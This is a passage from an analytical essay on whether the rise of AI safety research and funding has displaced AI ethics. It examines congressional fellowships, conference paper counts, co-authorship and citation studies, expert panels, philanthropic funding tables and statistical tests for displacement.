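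The fellows gave AI safety better access to Congress than most causes can buy for $3 million, a small sum compared with what technology companies spend on lobbying. It is much less clear that ethics lost anything as a result, because Raji and Venkatasubramanian predicted harm to other legislation but did not report that any had occurred.

The nine forums that Schumer and his three colleagues held in late 2023 are a rough test of the fellows' influence, since the fellows worked in their offices. Only one forum was mainly about guarding against catastrophe, and another was about national security. Five covered the workforce, high-impact uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. The fellows didn't stop the senators from giving most of the forums to present harms, though they may have had little chance to change the list, because Schumer had announced most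 of the subjects in June.

Congress never passed the licensing plan. Later criticism described the fellows as allies of national-security conservatives. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes effective altruists and security hawks as supporters of limits on chip exports to China. That alliance may help explain why testing for dangerous capabilities survived the change of president when rules on discrimination didn't.

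According to Bordelon, the network's supporters and critics agreed that it had grown because Congress had so few staff who understood technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped offices would one day have enough experts of their own. A fellow who fills a vacant position displaces someone only if the office would otherwise have found another person. Ethics funders could legally have paid for fellows too, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress already did. The number of advisers could therefore grow much more easily than the number of bills a senator could get passed in a year.

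## Measuring status directly

Grants and news mentions are poor measures of status. A donor may fund a field because it is weak, and a reporter may mention a researcher only to ridicule them. Status depends on whose judgement outsiders accept when the two fields disagree, and on who gets scarce positions. Five kinds of records measure it better, though each can mislead.

| Record | What would suggest higher rank | What could mislead |
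|---|---|---|
| Citations between the fields | One field relies on the other's findings much more than the reverse | Passing or hostile citations, and differences in the fields' size |
| Places at major conferences | Keynote talks, prizes, control of the programme | Accepted papers, since a conference can accept more of them |
| Seats on expert panels | The chair and the lead writers | Seats added for balance, with little say over the text |
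| Invitations to testify | Witnesses at hearings on AI in general | Hearings on a subject that belongs to one field |
| Quotation in the press | Reporters ask the person about questions outside their own field | Quotes that the reporter goes on to dispute |

### Papers at the big conferences

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted the safety and ethics papers among 69,290 that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences are about machine learning or language processing, and three are about ethics and society. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as mainly about safety, ethics, reliability or something else. In a second pass, a model removed papers that treated safety or ethics as a side issue, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

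| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |

Ethics papers increased in number and as a share of the total, but safety papers overtook them. Safety research rose sharply in 2024, from 160 papers (1.5% of the total) to 580 (4.0%). This was soon after the public warnings about extinction, but also soon after ChatGPT gave researchers a new kind of system to study.

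Safety's lead of 69 papers in 2025 is too small to be sure of. When Silva had a different language model repeat the second pass on a sample, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The lead is more convincing at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, with 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers.

Safety papers did not push ethics papers out of those seven conferences, which published about two-thirds of all ethics papers over the six years. The share of ethics papers at specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025. The ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers.

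Most of the safety papers also deal with subjects other than catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters are about interpretability, attacks on language models, or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with controlling hostile AI, deception by AI, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. Safety research may therefore succeed at these conferences because machine-learning researchers respect technical work on language models, rather than because they have come to respect warnings of extinction.

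Silva is more concerned with the authority to define harm. Most of AI companies' published safety frameworks set a threshold at which the risk of weapons or cyberattacks requires action, but set none for racial discrimination. The chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere are exceptions. Only three of the 254 conference papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Ethics researchers could therefore publish more than ever and still have little influence over what companies treat as an emergency.

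A count of accepted papers can't show which field ranks higher, because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Keynote talks and prizes are much scarcer, so a study of rank would count those by field and year. It would also compare acceptance rates to check whether reviewers had come to favour safety or had just received more safety papers.

### Co-authors and references

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to narrow these down to 6,442 on safety or ethics. The 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords counted as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 counted as mixed. The two pure groups are almost equal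 in size partly because this study's definition of safety includes more work on reliability than Silva's does.

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If safety and ethics authors had paired up at random, about half would have been. The divide also shows up in longer chains of co-authors. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels.

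The 83.1% figure makes the two fields look more separate than they are. It is consistent with the paper's separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if every collaboration joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have left out authors with a mixed record or assigned each to one field. Authors with a mixed record are 51% of the group, though a single keyword from the other field was enough to make a record mixed.

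The paper also calls the links between the fields extremely fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share of the paths to zero in both the real and shuffled networks, as expected, since the top 1% is only about 46 people.

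Citations come closer to measuring respect than co-authorship does, because researchers can respect people they have never written with. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) mapped citations for the ethics conference FAccT from 2018 to 2021, grouping its papers, the papers they cited and the papers that cited them into clusters. The ten largest clusters covered subjects such as fairness in machine learning, privacy, and bias in computer vision, and none was about AI safety. A smaller safety cluster could have existed, and the citation data were incomplete. Still, the two fields seem to have had little to do with each other well before the quarrel of 2023.

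*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) has the best evidence on how the two fields treat each other in print. The study covers 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and its sister conference AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how directly each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

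| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Confront the other field | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Place the two fields' concerns side by side | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Bring the two fields together on a shared problem | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Safety papers refer to ethics more often than ethics papers refer to safety, but this is weak evidence that ethics has higher status. More than four-fifths of the papers that refer to the other field do so only in passing. Ethics was also the much larger field in 2020, so its early authors had less safety research to cite.

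Open hostility is very rare and comes mostly from ethics, which accounts for 26 of the confrontational papers, compared with six from safety. Some ethics authors argue that fear of losing control of AI assumes abilities that real systems often lack. Others say that attention to future threats hides harm already being done. These authors may resent a rival field that is overtaking theirs. The imbalance may also arise because ethics conferences publish philosophers and social scientists, who routinely criticise other schools of thought, while a paper on a training method rarely needs to mention its opponents.

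The small numbers also depend on difficult judgements. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only fair to moderate. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the later agreement isn't an independent check.

They didn't study money. They list as an open question whether some funding sources encourage confrontation instead of cooperation, and say that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of confrontation. Their results therefore can't show whether an ethics researcher attacks AI safety because of its wealth, rank or ideas.

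### Guest lists and expert panels

A guest list is closer to a public ranking, because the organiser has to leave people out. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that the size of the venue and the wish for a focused meeting limited attendance at the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Places were to be split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society.

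The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the organisations that attended. Of the 23 academic and civil-society organisations listed alphabetically from A to F, six work mainly on AI safety: the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute. Four work mainly on ethics: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Centre for Democracy and Technology. The other 13 are mostly universities, academies and general think tanks.

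The count would be six each if it included the African Commission on Human and People's Rights and Harvard's Berkman center, which helped run the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The list also omits the names of the researchers whom universities sent. At least the organisers did not shut out the critics. Amba Kak of AI Now had complained that technology leaders were deciding who counted as an expert, and her institute got a place at a summit about the other field's main concern.

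Companies were better represented at the AI Safety Summit than either field. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations on the attendee list, half of them headquartered in the United States.

The Senate's nine AI forums in 2023 are harder to use as a ranking because most had a set subject, from elections to what Fortune (2023) listed as "doomsday scenarios". Julia Stoyanovich, who studies responsible AI at New York University, took part in the fourth forum, on "high impact AI", according to NYU Tandon's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ tracker*. She could take part without ranking above anyone from AI safety. Counting the guests from each field across all nine forums would mostly measure which subjects the senators had chosen. Even the "doomsday" forum covered both near-term and long-term risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *US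 Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, which also gives attendee lists.

The opening forum is a better test because it was about AI in general. VentureBeat reported that the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other technology chiefs, along with leaders from unions, the film industry and civil-rights groups. As at Bletchley, the most prominent guests came from companies. If senators regarded any group as the leading authority on AI, it may have been technology executives, which would mean that safety and ethics were competing for second place.

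The International AI Safety Report lists people from both fields together. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The January 2025 edition names 96 people, according to Roytburg and Miller's reference list, and the 2026 edition names 92, according to Silva's. Most are government nominees, economists or computer scientists who don't clearly belong to either field.

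The 2025 edition included at least five well-known people from each field. Those from ethics included Deborah Raji, Arvind Narayanan, his co-author Sayash Kapoor, Hoda Heidari (who worked on the FAccT study) and Alondra Nelson (who led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights). Those from safety included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Sören Mindermann and Mantas Mazeika. Raji and Heidari are not on the 2026 list, while Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shalaleh Rismani, who have both studied how the two fields relate, joined it.

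By that rough count the fields were about equal. But Bengio, the only chair, is among the best-known people to have warned of catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller also complain that international reports on AI safety, including the 2025 edition, have largely neglected bias and fairness. If they are right, ethics researchers were on the panel but had little influence over what it wrote about. Comparing drafts of the report with its contributors' comments would measure that influence better than counting names.

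### A test for status competition

The clearest sign of status competition would be hostility that depends on a field's position relative to the other, even when both fields are gaining. For each field and year, the test could take this form:

change in hostility = a + b × (change in the field's own resources) + c × (change in its standing relative to the other field)

If the fields are fighting over resources, *b* should be negative, because a field becomes less hostile as it gains money or staff. If they are fighting over rank, *c* should be negative, because a field becomes more hostile as it falls behind. Both could be true, or *b* and *c* could both be near zero because hostility comes from something else.

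The conference figures allow this test. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, but ethics lost its lead over safety. If paper counts indicate status, ethics authors should have become more hostile, particularly at conferences where safety pulled furthest ahead. Safety authors should have been more hostile in 2020, when ethics had more than nine times as many papers. If ethics authors were more hostile throughout, rank would be a poor explanation.

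None of the studies described here compares hostility with either field's standing over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closest because they measure hostility, but their 26 confrontational ethics papers work out at about three a year, too few to show a trend. Researchers would probably need to add open letters, interviews and social-media posts, where much of the quarrel took place. They would also have to measure standing at an earlier date than hostility, because a field that attacks others may lose invitations as a result.

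Without such a test, the clustering of co-authors could have at least three explanations. The fields may be rivals, their members may have trained in different methods, or they may disagree about how large the risks are.

Fairly good evidence supports the second explanation. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers, and they valued research with human participants less than sociotechnical researchers did. Some interviewees had little experience of such research or knew nobody who could help with it. Status also mattered, but within a discipline. One technical researcher avoided studies with human participants because she wanted recognition as a theorist and expected colleagues to dismiss such studies as women's work.

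The survey gives less support to the third explanation. Researchers from different disciplines broadly agreed on how serious four risks were, including human extinction, though those in governance thought the risks were more imminent. But most respondents came from a conference for both communities, and 77 of the 93 worked in more than one area. People with no interest in meeting the other side may disagree much more.

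That conference, run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would be a good place to study status competition, because both fields share one programme. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees, a governance researcher with more than ten years' experience, felt that "the safety groups have money and presence" there. Researchers could count its keynote speakers by field each year and ask people from both fields whether they felt welcome. If ethics researchers became more resentful as their share of the keynotes fell, even in years when more of them attended, it would be hard to attribute their resentment to a shortage of money.

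## Testing for displacement

To test for displacement, a researcher would want yearly totals for both fields, collected in the same way. Something close to a yearly total exists for AI safety from 2023 onwards. For AI ethics, the nearest substitute is the sum of the few programmes with yearly figures, which misses most direct grants from foundations such as Ford and MacArthur.

### The two series on one scale

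| Year | Safety, $ million | Ethics, $ million | Ethics' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.5 | 4.3 | 29% |
| 2019 | 40 | 24 | 38% |
| 2023 | 80 | 21 | 21% |
| 2026 (expected) | 1,270 | up to 100 | up to 7% |

The ethics column includes the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative until 2022, Mozilla from 2019 (counted at its 2023 rate), and Ford's 2023 grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR. The figure for 2026 is Humanity AI's average yearly pledge.

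Safety money grew by about 19% a year from 2019 to 2023, and will have grown by about 150% a year from 2023 to 2026 if funders meet their targets. Ethics money fell slightly in the first period and rose by up to 68% a year in the second. Dividing the change in ethics money by the change in safety money gives a displacement coefficient of about −0.08 for the first period and +0.07 for the second. Neither figure is much evidence for or against displacement, because the early fall happened when one programme ended and part of the later rise comes from counting more grants. Humanity AI's pledge includes its members' own grants, which the earlier rows mostly leave out.

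The fall in ethics' share is better supported. Even if the safety totals are off by 25% and the ethics totals by a factor of two, ethics had at least 19% of the money in 2019 and will have at most about 17% in 2026.

A correlation of yearly changes needs consecutive years, and the safety series has only three before the 2026 forecast. Ford's support for the league and DAIR covers the same years. So does the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's total giving, which began with a $66.4 million round in December 2023, according to *AI Is Here, for Better and for Worse*. McGovern funds much more than ethics, and Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* lists recipients that advise small farmers and forecast needs in disaster medicine. But including its giving shows how the choice of series changes the correlation.

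| Series | Change in 2024 | Change in 2025 | Correlation with safety, in dollars | Correlation with safety, in percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, main funders | +$165 million (206%) | +$202 million (82%) | | |
| Ford to the league and DAIR | +$0.3 million (33%) | +$0.6 million (50%) | +1 | −1 |
| McGovern, all grants | +$7.1 million (11%) | +$2.3 million (3%) | −1 | +1 |

Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation has to be perfect. Its sign depends on the choice of series and units, so either side could use this table to support its case.

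Ten yearly changes would be better, but still not enough. When a researcher estimates the coefficient from yearly changes, the standard error is roughly

noise in the ethics changes ÷ (spread of the safety changes × √(number of changes − 1))

Before 2024, safety money grew by about $13 million in an average year. This example assumes that the yearly changes had a spread of $15 million and that ethics money was about $25 million a year. If the true ethics total usually lay between half and double the measured one, the typical error was about $9 million. A yearly change contains two such errors, which together come to about $12.5 million. The standard error is then 12.5 ÷ (15 × 3), or 0.28, and the 95% margin is 0.64 either way. An estimate of zero would be consistent with ethics losing or gaining up to 64 cents for each extra dollar of safety money.

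That calculation is generous because it assumes that measurement is the only source of noise. Events unrelated to AI safety also affect funding for AI ethics. For example, the police killings of 2020 led American foundations to give more for work on bias.

Adding recent years may not help much, even though safety's yearly changes have become so large. If the gaps in the safety series are filled by linear interpolation, 2026 alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the variation over ten years. The estimate would then mostly compare 2026 with earlier years, and it could reflect the many other things that happened in 2026.

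Full displacement is easier to rule out by common sense than by statistics. Safety's yearly funding will have grown by about $1.19 billion since 2023. If ethics had lost a dollar for each dollar safety gained, it would be receiving almost $1.3 billion a year without that growth. That is about 13 times Humanity AI's yearly pledge, and it is hard to think of donors who would have given that much.

However, even a very small coefficient could mean a large loss for ethics, because safety is now a much larger field. At −0.05, ethics would be losing about $60 million a year, more than half of Humanity AI's yearly pledge. Researchers could not detect that loss with any data series available today.

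### Donors who give to both

The table shows the funders with identifiable money in both fields in 2026. The percentages use a safety total of $1,850 million, which is Manifund's forecast including the OpenAI Foundation. The ethics total is about $131 million: Humanity AI's $100 million, Schmidt Sciences' studies of jobs, and all of Coefficient Giving's programme on AI and wellbeing, at the top of its range.

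| Funder | Safety money | Share of safety | Ethics money | Share of ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | 54% | Up to $30 million | Up to 23% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 14% | Not published | Unknown |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | 1% | $1.5 million | 1% |
| Packard Foundation | About $0.2 million | Under 0.1% | $10 million, if Humanity AI's members pay equal shares | 8% |

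Schmidt's $20 million is an estimate by Manifund, since the foundation hasn't published a total. If only Schmidt and Packard count as donors to both fields, such donors supply 1% of safety money and 9% of ethics money. Adding Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation raises those figures to 69% and at least 32%. Most of the difference depends on whether a programme about health in poorer countries counts as AI ethics, and Coefficient may spend much less than $30 million a year on it.

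Some overlap between the fields exists only within individual projects. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, received money from both the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Open Philanthropy, so the two fields could meet in one study without either funder supporting both.

Low donor overlap limits direct displacement, because a funder can't move money out of a field it doesn't support. Even on the broad count, the known shared donors could withdraw only about $41 million from ethics. New ethics donors also tend to come from fields far from AI safety. In *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025), the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which works on health, presents DAIR's research as consistent with its own aims. If the foundation lost interest in DAIR, it would be more likely to fund another health or equity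 project than alignment work.

But ethics groups can also miss out on money without a shared donor moving it elsewhere, for example when they compete for policymakers' attention. The European AI & Society Fund complained in 2023 that the Future of Life Institute, which it described as largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation, attended many of the same policy forums as the Fund's grantees. Officials who didn't know the difference would take the institute's views as those of civil society. A rights group could therefore lose influence over a law to an organisation that had never applied to the same foundation, and later find it harder to show donors what it had achieved.

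Safety funding could also slow the growth of ethics research by drawing away staff, even if every ethics donor gave as much as before. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to ask for larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for the best people. Some of the European Fund's grantees could offer only short contracts, which they called borderline precarious. Someone who studies how models reach their decisions could work for either kind of employer, and the higher offer would probably come from a safety organisation.

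New donors may matter most for displacement. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety. It also said in a post that many of its main grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from someone else could allow that foundation to give about another dollar. This makes safety look like good value to a rich person who has just started to worry about AI and hasn't chosen a cause. In the same post, Coefficient Giving said that groups working on European policy benefit from identifiably European funders. Safety organisations therefore have a reason to approach foundations that European ethics groups also want as funders, even though the two fields now share few donors.

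### Four shocks

A sudden event that affects only one field can provide some of the comparison that a short series lacks, but none of the four events below quite meets that condition.

| Shock | What a fixed pool predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FTX collapse, November 2022 | Ethics gains what safety loses | Ford's support for the league and DAIR rose from $0.5 million to $0.9 million in 2023, while European ethics groups reported a shortage |
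| Extinction warnings, spring 2023 | Ethics loses grants and coverage | Ford raised its support again, and ten foundations pledged more than $200 million in November |
| Change of US government, January 2025 | Safety gains what ethics loses | Rights groups lost federal money, and safety philanthropy grew by $202 million from its usual funders |
| Growth of both fields, 2025–2026 | Ethics shrinks as safety grows | Ten foundations pledged $500 million, while safety money nearly tripled |

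FTX failed for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes its collapse useful for testing displacement, but its donors lost their money and so couldn't move it to another field. The collapse is therefore a test only of indirect effects, such as whether a scandal involving a prominent effective altruist made foundations more willing to listen to ethics groups. Ford approved its larger grants nine months later. But ChatGPT had come out less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so any change in donors' behaviour in 2023 has at least two possible causes.

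The warnings of spring 2023 had the same problem, because ChatGPT had already made the public curious. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) concluded from the search and follower data described earlier that the warnings had probably not drawn attention away from present harms. The November pledge suggests the same about money, although some of the ten foundations may have decided on their contributions before the warnings. American support for work on bias was probably already declining, which could have made any effect of the warnings worse.

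The new American government was mainly a shock to groups working on rights, so we can use it to test for displacement in the other direction. Digital-rights organisations, which overlap with AI ethics but also work on censorship and security, lost a lot of funding. According to Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of Trump*, the cuts closed the media charity Internews's Civic Defenders Initiative, and the State Department sent Freedom House a termination order. One organisation, speaking anonymously, complained of trends "pitting groups against each other" for the remaining money, though they were competing with other rights groups.

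Private foundations didn't simply fill the gap. A representative of a network of human-rights funders told Newsday that many foundations were being very cautious because they feared the government might freeze their assets. If ethics groups received less in 2025, this fear explains the drop more directly than the growth of AI safety does. AI safety groups also didn't need the money that rights groups lost, because most of the growth in safety funding came from Coefficient, whose staff had become convinced that time was short.

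The last shock is the best evidence for an expanding pool, but also the hardest to interpret. Both fields announced far more money in 2025 and 2026 than before. In Europe, the European AI & Society Fund had 14 contributing foundations in 2023 and 18 by the time of its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Coefficient also expanded its other work. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, in what Coefficient called a one-off surge. Its AI grants evidently did not have to come out of its global health funding that year.

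AI itself could be the single cause of all this, since the technology has frightened some donors and enriched others. TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and staff of Anthropic hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Paying out a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion annually. Budgets that rise together for this reason are weak evidence of how one field's growth affects the other.

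The core of AI ethics may also be short of money even when total funding rises. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that the newest philanthropic programmes, including Humanity AI and McGovern's $73.5 million for 144 organisations in 2024, pay for awareness of AI's problems and neglect audits of actual systems. It also cites an analysis of two decades of EU research funding, which found that less than a third of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy, ethics or responsibility. On this account, auditors are losing funding to training courses and useful AI tools, and AI safety has little to do with it.

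### Where a pool really is fixed

Once set, a budget is a fixed pool until the next one. For example, the European AI & Society Fund describes a call from the European Union's programme on citizens, equality and rights that had €16 million for five priorities. Only one priority dealt with rights in the digital age, which included accountability for automated decisions. The minimum grant was €75,000, so the call could support at most 213 projects. Money for an extra project on biased algorithms had to come from another project, most likely one on another human right.

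Ethics groups also compete with one another. The European AI & Society Fund's *It's About People* reports on a meeting of more than 50 funders at MozFest, Mozilla's festival. It says grantees often spend huge amounts of time distinguishing themselves from organisations that do similar work, and that funders have the power to stop this. The sums at stake are small, averaging about €129,000 per organisation in the fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*.

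Sometimes funders hold back for reasons other than a shortage of money. One trustee of a European foundation became interested in AI and paid for part of two conferences, but the foundation was unlikely to go further because its staff thought the subject was too technical. That foundation would not give more if AI safety work ended.

When ethics groups describe lost or threatened income, they mostly discuss their donors' own plans. Several of the European Fund's grantees, for example, worried about strategic reviews at their main funders. Gebru told Communications of the ACM that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted but she didn't know how long they would last. These accounts include no example of a grant that went to AI safety instead.

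The clearest complaints that AI safety has taken money come from other parts of effective altruism. Jacco's analysis of the movement's grants, which he later partly withdrew, suggested that global health was starting to lose money to AI and other long-term causes in 2025. In the comments on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, one reader objected to the finding that money for catastrophic risks other than AI had held steady. The reader said that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter, had been forced to shrink drastically, and that two other research groups had also become smaller. The finding used only Open Philanthropy's grants, so it and the reader's account could both be correct.

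If AI safety displaces anything, it is most likely to displace these neighbouring fields. Their organisations apply to the same donors as AI safety groups, employ people with similar training and make the same argument about preventing catastrophe. The readers' comments are only anecdotes, but they describe a budget shared with AI safety, which AI ethics mostly lacks according to the donor table.

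Safety and ethics do compete for a fixed pool in a few places. The Packard Foundation took part of its money for scientists' meetings on AI safety from its democracy and rights budget, which could otherwise have gone to a rights group. The Bletchley organisers gave three of their four discussions of risk to safety. A Senate office with one vacancy for a technology adviser can take a Horizon fellow or someone from a civil-rights group. In each case one field's gain is the other's immediate loss, whatever happens to total money and attention. Packard's contribution was small, though, and such losses matter to AI ethics as a whole only if they happen often or if the same side keeps losing.

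### What ethics might have received

A critic can accept all of this and still make a serious argument that ethics, though it grew, may have missed its best chance to grow faster. The field entered the 2020s with more than a third of the visible money, a decade of research, and scandals that newspapers had already exposed. Then ChatGPT drew worldwide attention to AI. In 2023, donors who wanted to reduce its harms might have found Gebru or Buolamwini first, but many instead met people who warned of extinction and could offer advisers and matching funds.

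This argument needs only modest numbers. By the generous estimate given earlier, new donors account for 38% of the growth in safety money in 2026, or about $390 million. If those donors would otherwise have given 15% of it to ethics, ethics lost about $60 million a year, the same amount as a coefficient of −0.05 implies. This could happen without anyone canceling a grant, so Ford's and MacArthur's records would look the same as they do now.

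Some of the new donors probably hadn't already settled on a field and would have been open to funding ethics. The European AI & Society Fund names Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, and Eric Schmidt among technology founders who set up funds concerned with technology. The Chronicle of Philanthropy said Pierre Omidyar's organisation took a mixed approach, funding both scientific uses of AI and groups that campaign for privacy and regulation.

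Others almost certainly would not have, since technology billionaires mostly preferred to pay for AI's benefits. Many of Longview's and Coefficient's clients presumably came to them because they already cared about catastrophe or effective altruism. Without AI safety, they might have given to pandemic research or global health. So 15% seems high, though a few very rich exceptions could be enough to reach it.

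Warnings about AI catastrophe may also have brought money to ethics. When Humanity AI began, The Chronicle of Philanthropy described its aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over AI. Those developers had spent two years telling the public that their products might end the world, which probably worried foundation trustees. If the warnings brought in a fifth of Humanity AI's $100 million a year, ethics gained $20 million a year that it wouldn't otherwise have had. Safety could both take money from ethics and bring money to it, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

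Better grant data could make displacement easier to test. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) extracted more than 10 million American grants made between 2010 and 2019, and identified 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, among organisations that fund or carry out research. It used the network of past grants to predict which funders were most likely to support a given recipient. It also found that relationships between funders and recipients become more entrenched over time, which suggests that displacement would appear first among young groups with no regular donor.

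A researcher could train a similar model on grants made before 2022 and use it to predict which foundations would begin to support AI ethics after ChatGPT's release. If the predicted donors who didn't fund ethics disproportionately funded safety, that would be evidence of displacement, whereas finding that they funded neither field would be evidence against it. The model would miss gifts by individuals, who don't have to publish them.

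The best evidence on individual donors is in their advisers' files. Coefficient and Longview know what their clients supported before they took advice, and perhaps what else they considered. Records of matching offers would be especially useful, because an offer makes giving to safety more attractive from a known date. If donors who received an offer then gave less to ethics than similar donors who hadn't, the difference would be close to a direct measurement of displacement. Foundations could add their lists of rejected applications, with the grant that won in each round. A hundred such decisions from funders who considered both fields would be more informative than another ten years of funding totals.
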